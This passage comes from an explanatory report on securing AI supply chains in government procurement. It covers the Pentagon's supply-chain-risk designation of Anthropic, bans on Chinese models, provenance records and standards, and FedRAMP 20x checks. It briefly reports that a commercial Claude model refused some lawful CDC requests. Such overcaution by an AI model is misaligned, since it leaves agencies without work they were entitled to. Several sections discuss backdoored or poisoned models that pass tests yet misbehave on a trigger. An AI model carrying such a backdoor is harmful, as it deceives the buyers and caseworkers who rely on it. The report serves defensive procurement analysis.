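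Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress required. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

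The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from the purchases that section 4713 covers, but civilian agencies can still buy it.

### Whether a supplier's power to change its model is a risk

The Pentagon's argument changed during the litigation. Michael's original memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied with evidence, which the government did not contest, that a deployed Claude model is a fixed file on systems Anthropic can't reach. According to the same evidence, Anthropic can change the model only by training a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use.

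The government then argued that the danger was in the next version, which Anthropic could "poison" before delivery. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Katsas suggested at the same hearing that the Pentagon would still be concerned even without a remote off switch, because the model was unpredictable.

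Some evidence suggests that a supplier's own rules can interfere with government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a commercial version of Claude that refused some of its requests. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and nobody at the agency appears to have suspected malice. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. The statement comes from a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court.

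Anthropic's lawyer answered that the Pentagon could simply decline to buy Claude (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). Government lawyers objected that this would not keep Claude out of other contractors' products. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules also cover subcontractors, and that the Pentagon had not explained why those rules were inadequate.

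The Pentagon had a better technical argument than the one in its memo. Lin noted that nothing in the record explained why testing each new model would fail to reveal hidden biases. Published experiments provide an explanation by showing that a model can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when it meets a trigger. A new version from any supplier is therefore a real supply-chain risk, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That risk justifies checking every update, but the government needs a further reason to single out one company. The reason it gave was its loss of trust in Anthropic.

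### What a ban costs

Bans on Chinese suppliers would exclude the strongest open-weight models. A benefits agency that only drafts letters might manage well with a weaker model. It would lose more if the ban led it to use a hosted model, because the agency could no longer keep its own copy of the weights.

A designation can also affect companies other than its target. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the Pentagon's actions, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk. A firm like D might respond by choosing the supplier least likely to clash with the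 government, even if another supplier's model is safer.

Bans are also hard to apply to models that several companies have changed. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to remove Chinese censorship. DeepSeek has also published a model that it made by further training Meta's Llama. A ban on everything "developed by DeepSeek" clearly covers the modified Llama but perhaps not R1 1776, although most of what R1 1776 learned came from DeepSeek. Freshfields notes that the defence act extends to "successor AI" from DeepSeek and High-Flyer's affiliates, and that nobody knows how broadly officials will interpret this. A ban on models would also not cover training data that a banned model had generated.

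To enforce any of these rules, an agency has to know which base model a model was built from. If B had started from a Chinese model and said nothing, as Cursor did with Kimi, D could promise the agency in good faith, but wrongly, that it used no Chinese AI. Freshfields expects contractors to have to certify that they comply, with penalties for false claims, but D can't do that reliably without knowing what B started from. A ban also gives B a stronger reason to hide the base model. The agency could compare the model's answers with those of likely base models, but it would first have to guess which ones to try. To enforce a ban, the agency would need the same signed statements from A, B and C that would let it check the assistant.

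### When trust is all a buyer has

Supporters of bans can fairly reply that no general method can show that a model contains no backdoor, and that better records don't help if the developer is the attacker. A buyer who can't test for a danger has to decide whom to trust, and a supplier that must obey a hostile government is a poor choice however well its model performs.

This is a strong argument against relying on a potentially hostile developer for important work, but a weaker one for relaxing scrutiny of a friendly developer. Trusting an American developer only addresses the risk of deliberate harm by the company. An outsider can still poison its training data through the public web, and intruders can alter its files, as they did at SolarWinds.

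A buyer can also limit the damage from a model it doesn't fully trust. The benefits agency can run the weights on machines with no outside connection, give the assistant no power over payments, and have a caseworker check each deadline against the rules. With those precautions, a Chinese open-weight model with complete records might be safer than an American one whose history nobody can trace. Nobody has time to check the output of a military system that must act in seconds, so the Pentagon has good reason to refuse a supplier under an adversary's control even without evidence of tampering.

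## Open standards, independent assessment and checks during operation

An agency that has decided to trust a supplier still needs to know that the supplier works carefully and continues to do so after the sale. Published standards save the agency from writing every requirement itself. The benefits agency could name a standard in its contract with D, the integrator, and ask for evidence that D and its suppliers meet it. How much the agency learns depends on who checks and whether they examine the model or only the companies' procedures.

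### The British code and the European standard

Britain published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification that April and into a full European standard, EN 304 223, in December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard also draws on guidelines from British and US cyber agencies.

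ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) contains 13 principles, divided into numbered provisions. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, which a supplier can ignore and still conform. These provisions matter most for the letter-drafting assistant:

| Provision | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.1-1 | Required | An inventory of assets and how they depend on one another |
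| 5.2.3-2 | Required | A documented reason for using any model or component that is poorly documented or secured |
| 5.2.3-3 | Required | Fresh evaluations of any released model that a firm intends to use |
| 5.2.4-1.2 | Required | Hashes for model components that a developer passes to others |
| 5.2.4-2 | Required | A record of where public training data came from and how the developer obtained it |
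| 5.2.4-2.1 | Recommended | The source of the data, such as a web address, and the time of collection |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Recommended | Independent security testers with relevant skills |
| 5.4.1-2 | Recommended | New security tests after a major update, as if for a new model |

ETSI counts anyone who creates or adapts a model as a developer, so its standard covers firm C, which could escape GSA's contract clause. C would have to publish a hash of its compressed file. If somebody discovered that an attacker had controlled a website for a week, A could use its records of training data to check whether it had collected text from that site that week.

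But C wouldn't have to sign a statement that it made its file from B's model. D could also use a model with almost no documentation if it recorded a reason, such as having no other supplier, assessed the risk, added safeguards and told users. This exception is realistic because many good models have poor records, but it means a conforming system can still have an unknown history. The agency could close some of these gaps if its contract required the recommended independent testing and retesting.

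The standard doesn't appoint an assessor. A companion document, TS 104 216, gives guidance on evaluating a system against the provisions, and D could use it to assess itself. Some of the evidence, such as hashes and test results, concerns the artefacts, and an outsider with the files could check it. Much of the rest concerns procedures, including staff training and incident plans.

### Standards from NIST, ISO and IEEE

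NIST's Secure Software Development Framework lists good practices for software producers, and a 2024 supplement adapts them to AI. The framework recommends that producers collect and share provenance data for the components of each release (PS.3.2). The supplement adds a recommendation to check training and fine-tuning data for poisoning and tampering before use (PW.3). NIST does not certify anyone against the framework, but the US government drew on it for its self-attestation form.

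NIST also maintains a catalogue of security controls for government systems. In August 2025 it proposed AI overlays, which select controls from the catalogue and adapt them to a particular use, such as a generative assistant or an agent. US agencies already assess a system's controls before authorising it, by examining documents, interviewing staff and running tests. An overlay would give the benefits agency's assessors a list of what to check in the assistant. They would examine the system itself, but all its controls could work properly even if the model had a backdoor.

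ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. A private certification body reviews the organisation's documents, interviews its staff and samples its records, then issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with yearly follow-up audits. Control A.7.5 requires a process for recording the provenance of data. An auditor would check that D had such a process and used it, but wouldn't check the weights in C's file. The certificate covers only the activities D chose to include, so the agency should read its scope.

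Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. Later that year, infrastructure bugs degraded its Claude models' answers for weeks. This did not contradict the certificate, which did not cover the quality of answers. The certificate also does not refer to a particular model version, so it can remain valid through many updates without giving a buyer any information about them.

IEEE 3119 is a standard for buyers that covers five processes, from the work an agency does before inviting bids to monitoring the signed contract. The agency applies the standard to its own purchase, so it still needs staff who can judge the supplier's answers.

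| Standard | Who checks | Main evidence | What they examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| British code and EN 304 223 | The supplier, the buyer or a tester whom one of them hires | Inventories, hashes, records and test results | Procedures and some artefacts |
| NIST secure development practices | Usually the supplier | Development records | Procedures |
| NIST overlays | The agency's assessors | Documents, interviews and tests | The controls around the running system |
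| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body that the supplier pays | Documents, interviews and sampled records | The organisation's management |
| IEEE 3119 | The buyer | Bidders' answers and the buyer's own evaluation | The purchase, including the supplier and its product |

### A routine for repeated checks

A certificate can't tell the agency what E's machines are running today. Continuous verification fills this gap by making the checks part of the assistant's routine operation. It could work like this:

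1. **At each load.** E's server verifies the signature on D's whole bundle, including the model, templates and settings, and refuses to start the assistant if any hash differs. Hardware attestation can report the result to the agency.
2. **Every day.** A program lists the software and models on E's machines and compares them with the AIBOM. Staff investigate anything extra or missing.
3. **When somebody announces a flaw.** A program searches the AIBOM for the affected component, and D states whether an attacker could exploit the flaw in the assistant.
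4. **After each change.** The agency reruns its tests if anyone has changed the model, the system prompt, the benefits rules or the serving software.
5. **After a failure.** E suspends the assistant or restores the last approved version.

The agency should keep its own list of approved hashes. If E kept the only copy, an intruder on E's machines could change both the file and the list.

Rerunning every test after every small edit would be expensive. Koch proposes attaching to each piece of evidence a list of the changes that would invalidate it, such as a new model, tool or policy. An edit to the system prompt would invalidate the results of the letter-writing tests but not C's proof of compression. If the list might be incomplete, the agency would repeat more tests. The system would also recheck the approval immediately before making a change. This is a design proposal, as is the full five-step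 routine, although suppliers and researchers have tried parts of the routine.

### When A releases a new version

If A releases an improved model, B has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new weights and C has to compress the result before D can put it into the assistant. All the files get new hashes, so D also needs new signed statements from the three firms, a new AIBOM and a new signature on the bundle.

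The agency verifies the statements and scans C's new file. It then runs the old and new assistants on the same 1,000 past cases, using D's actual system prompt. Suppose caseworkers find mistakes in 10 of the old assistant's letters and 18 of the new one's. A gap of this size could easily arise by chance, so the agency should test more cases before deciding. Because some mistakes matter more than others, the agency could also decide in advance that a single wrong appeal deadline will block the release.

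If the new version passes, it can draft a small share of the real letters at first, with caseworkers reading every one. If problems appear, E restores the entire old bundle, including the templates and search index, because nobody has tested the old model with the new templates. ETSI recommends in provision 5.2.1-3.1 that operators be able to restore a "known good state".

Sometimes the agency cannot safely return to the old model. If A released the new model because somebody had found a backdoor in the old one, going back would reintroduce the backdoor. The agency would have to suspend the assistant until the new model passed its tests.

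### When somebody finds a flaw in a library

Now suppose researchers announce a flaw in an image-processing library that lets an attacker take over a computer by sending it a malformed picture. The agency's matching program finds the library in the AIBOM because E's serving software installed it along with many other packages. But the assistant accepts only text, so a picture may never reach the library.

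D can explain this in a VEX statement, short for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange. This is a machine-readable notice of whether a known flaw affects a particular product. It gives one of four statuses:

| Status | Meaning | What the agency could do |
|---|---|---|
| Under investigation | D doesn't know yet | Restrict access and set a deadline for an answer |
| Affected | The flaw is a risk in this product | Install a fix, apply D's workaround or suspend the assistant |
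| Fixed | This version contains a fix | Confirm that E is running this version |
| Not affected | The flaw isn't a risk in this product | Test D's reason and record what would make it untrue |

If D declares the product "not affected", it should give a reason, such as that the product never runs the vulnerable code. This is only D's own claim, and D may want to avoid an urgent repair. The agency can test the claim by sending the assistant a harmless picture and confirming that the system rejects the picture before it reaches the library.

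The reason can also stop being true. If D later lets caseworkers upload scanned letters, pictures will reach the library and the old VEX statement will be wrong. The agency should therefore review its "not affected" statements whenever D adds a feature.

If the flaw does affect the assistant, E installs the corrected library and the agency runs a short set of tests. If a package is malicious, like the two LiteLLM versions that stole passwords, E must also replace every password and key the package could have read, because removing it doesn't recover what it stole.

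### Hosted models

Most of this routine fails if D builds the assistant on a hosted model, because the agency has no file to verify and the provider may change the model without notice. ETSI requires operators to tell users before updating a model (provision 5.2.3-4) and recommends that developers offer previews and interfaces with fixed versions (5.4.1-3). These provisions help only if the provider recognises a change as an update, and an engineer who adjusts the serving software may not consider that an update.

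The agency can still send the same test cases every day and compare the answers statistically with earlier ones. This would probably reveal a change that affected most letters, though perhaps not one that affected a rare type of case.

### What the FedRAMP 20x trials measured

FedRAMP, the US cloud authorisation programme, has tried repeated automated checks on real products. FedRAMP (2025) reported that approval under its older process had come to take more than a year, sometimes almost two, and that only a little more than 350 services had completed it in 13 years.

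The new process, FedRAMP 20x, replaces long written descriptions with Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of what a secure service achieves, such as logging and monitoring every change. The provider writes programs that test whether its service meets the indicators and publish the results in machine-readable form. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, which contains the rules for the trials, required providers to run these programs at least every three or seven days. Every three months, providers also had to do the checks that a machine couldn't, such as reviews of staff procedures. They had to treat a failed check as a vulnerability, even if the fault was in the checking program.

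Independent assessors examined the checking programs and assessed whether they covered the whole service. The assessors couldn't accept a screenshot as proof that a control worked. A company can tidy its systems the week before an annual audit, but this would be much harder with a check every three days.

FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports 26 complete submissions to the first 20x trial, which ran from April to September 2025 and covered low-risk uses. The first approvals came in late July, less than two months after submissions opened. FedRAMP finished only 13 reviews during the trial because demand was higher than expected. The second trial began in November 2025 and covered moderate-risk uses. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions, approving the first group on 6 March 2026 and six more services by 27 April (FedRAMP, 2026).

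These times are much shorter than before, but the comparison overstates the improvement. The second trial was open only to selected kinds of provider, and FedRAMP limited its first group to three so that it could meet a fast timetable. FedTech (2026) reports a goal of automating the checks for more than 80% of requirements.

FedRAMP opened the process more widely in August 2026, as it had announced in *Propelling Change* (2026). The first full certification at the moderate level came on 2 November, according to the programme's change log (FedRAMP, 2026), so there is still little evidence about the final rules. FedRAMP's website now labels approvals from the trials separately, which helps agencies avoid mistaking them for full certifications.

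FedRAMP concluded that the first trial had improved overall security. Its accounts of the two trials give the number of approvals, but not how many faults the repeated checks caught or whether approved services suffered fewer break-ins. It is reasonable to expect better security, but so far only faster approval has been measured.

### Whether anyone receives the warning

FedRAMP also checks whether suppliers answer their email. In 2025 the government repeatedly failed to reach cloud providers with an urgent warning about Cisco devices because the providers neglected their inboxes. FedRAMP now sends a test message every quarter. In July 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), 652 services responded and 10 didn't, despite several follow-up messages and attempts to reach them through their government customers. FedRAMP published the names of those 10 and gave them until 4 August to present a plan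 or lose their certification.

This test is technically simple, but a perfect AIBOM is useless if D never reads the notice about a flaw. The benefits agency could run the same test on D and E at almost no cost.

FedRAMP has also decided that the monthly scans most services relied on are insufficient. From 7 December 2026, providers must follow new rules that rank flaws by how exposed and exploitable they are, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. They must assume that an attacker can automate an attack unless they have evidence otherwise. This is a sensible principle for VEX statements too, because it requires the supplier to show that a flaw is harmless.

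### What cloud checks leave out

If E's data centre had a FedRAMP 20x certification, the agency would know a good deal about its accounts, networks and logs, but less about the model. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) has two indicators on supply-chain risk. One requires general reviews, and the other requires automatic monitoring of third-party software for new flaws. Neither mentions model weights, so E could meet both while running a backdoored file from C.

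However, providers have considerable freedom to design their own checks. E could add one that compares the hash of the loaded model with the agency's approved list and reports the result alongside those of the other checks. The agency could then use a reporting system that E already maintains.

### A trial of automated AIBOM checks

In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested automation closer to the agency's needs. Their software records an AI system's components before, during and after it runs, creates a signed AIBOM, and searches public databases for known flaws in the components. They designed it for secure research environments, where scientists analyse sensitive data such as health records.

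Across 17 data-analysis workflows with 6,520 software components, the software found 181 distinct vulnerabilities and raised 51 critical alerts. About 96% of its matches were correct, and it found about 91% of the flaws it should have found. The misses mostly involved undocumented components and unclear version numbers. An agency is likely to overlook a package that another package installs without recording it, as in the library example.

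The software also cut analyst time per round of checks from 110 minutes to 41. An agency that ran the checks weekly would save about 60 hours a year and still spend about 36, much of it deciding what to do about alerts. VEX statements could help, but Radanliev and colleagues note a shortage of tools that can act on them across different kinds of system.

In another test, they used the AIBOMs to rebuild software environments at other sites, and 98.7% of the result matched. The packaged software was identical, bit for bit, at three of four sites. The match was worse where a site's security rules blocked the software from looking up hashes on an outside service. An agency that isolates its machines would have the same problem and need its own copy of the lookup service.

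These results were measured in controlled tests and replayed workflows, not over months of live use. The workflow the paper describes in detail predicts cancer outcomes with a type of model far smaller than a language model. The flaws were known software vulnerabilities. The test gives no evidence that an AIBOM can reveal a backdoor in the weights, because a database can't list a backdoor that nobody has found.

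### Assessors and who pays them

An assessor whom a supplier chooses and pays has a reason to keep that supplier satisfied, because the supplier can hire somebody else next year. FedRAMP has this problem too. Its *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* explains that cloud providers hire their assessors directly, so the programme can't see what they pay. US law requires FedRAMP to review these costs regularly, and in January 2026 the programme proposed that companies report them.

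Companies objected that assessment costs were private business information, and some commenters warned that companies might falsify them. FedRAMP's *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026) announced the following month that the program had dropped the cost-reporting plan. The government therefore still can't easily tell whether an unusually cheap assessment was also unusually shallow.

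The trial rules for 20x reduced the conflict of interest in other ways. Providers had to submit the assessor's results unaltered, and the assessor couldn't recommend approval or rejection. FedRAMP made that decision and could assess some high-priority services itself, including certain AI services. But the rules let assessors advise the companies they were assessing, as long as this didn't compromise their objectivity. An assessor who has suggested a method may be slow to find fault with it. Assessors in the second trial also said they were unsure how deeply to test, so a lenient assessor could test very little.

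The benefits agency could avoid much of the conflict of interest by choosing and paying the tester itself. This would probably cost the agency about the same, since D would otherwise include the cost of testing in its price. It wouldn't increase the number of assessors, though, and the Pentagon's experience with CMMC shows that a rule can quickly require more assessors than exist. In the first 20x trial, the delay came from the government's reviewers, so an agency should also check that it has enough staff to read the reports.

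### The cost for small suppliers

Assessment has high fixed costs, which are hardest on small firms. Federal Times (2016) reported that four cloud providers going through the old FedRAMP process spent an average of $500,000 on outside assessment, $400,000 on documentation and $1.1 million on engineering, then $1 million a year on monitoring. These figures are ten years old and come from only four companies, so they can't be used to estimate the cost of FedRAMP 20x. Still, costs on this scale would probably deter a small firm that compresses models from seeking certification to win one contract with a benefits agency.

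The agency may not need to certify C. Paying a third party to repeat C's compression costs less than auditing C's management and gives better evidence about the file. B's work is harder to repeat, but the agency can still ask for B's training records. It can then spend most of its assessment budget on D and E, whose systems handle claimants' data every day.

### Keeping inventories confidential

Suppliers also object that a detailed AIBOM could help attackers. An attacker who knows that E runs a certain version of a library can attack as soon as somebody announces a flaw, without first probing E's machines. But the agency needs the same information just as urgently, to check whether it is exposed. D can give the agency the full inventory under a confidentiality agreement and publish only a short version. Since November 2026, FedRAMP's public marketplace has listed the third-party resources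 that each certified service depends on and how the service uses them, so suppliers can evidently disclose some dependencies and still sell to the government.

An AIBOM can expose trade secrets, including which datasets a developer used. Radanliev and colleagues suggest that an AIBOM refer to a dataset by an identifier and a hash, without including the data. This protects the contents, but anyone who has the same file can compute its hash and confirm that the developer used it. A developer worried about competitors or copyright claims could instead give the hashes to an independent assessor, who would compare them with the training records and tell the agency whether they matched.
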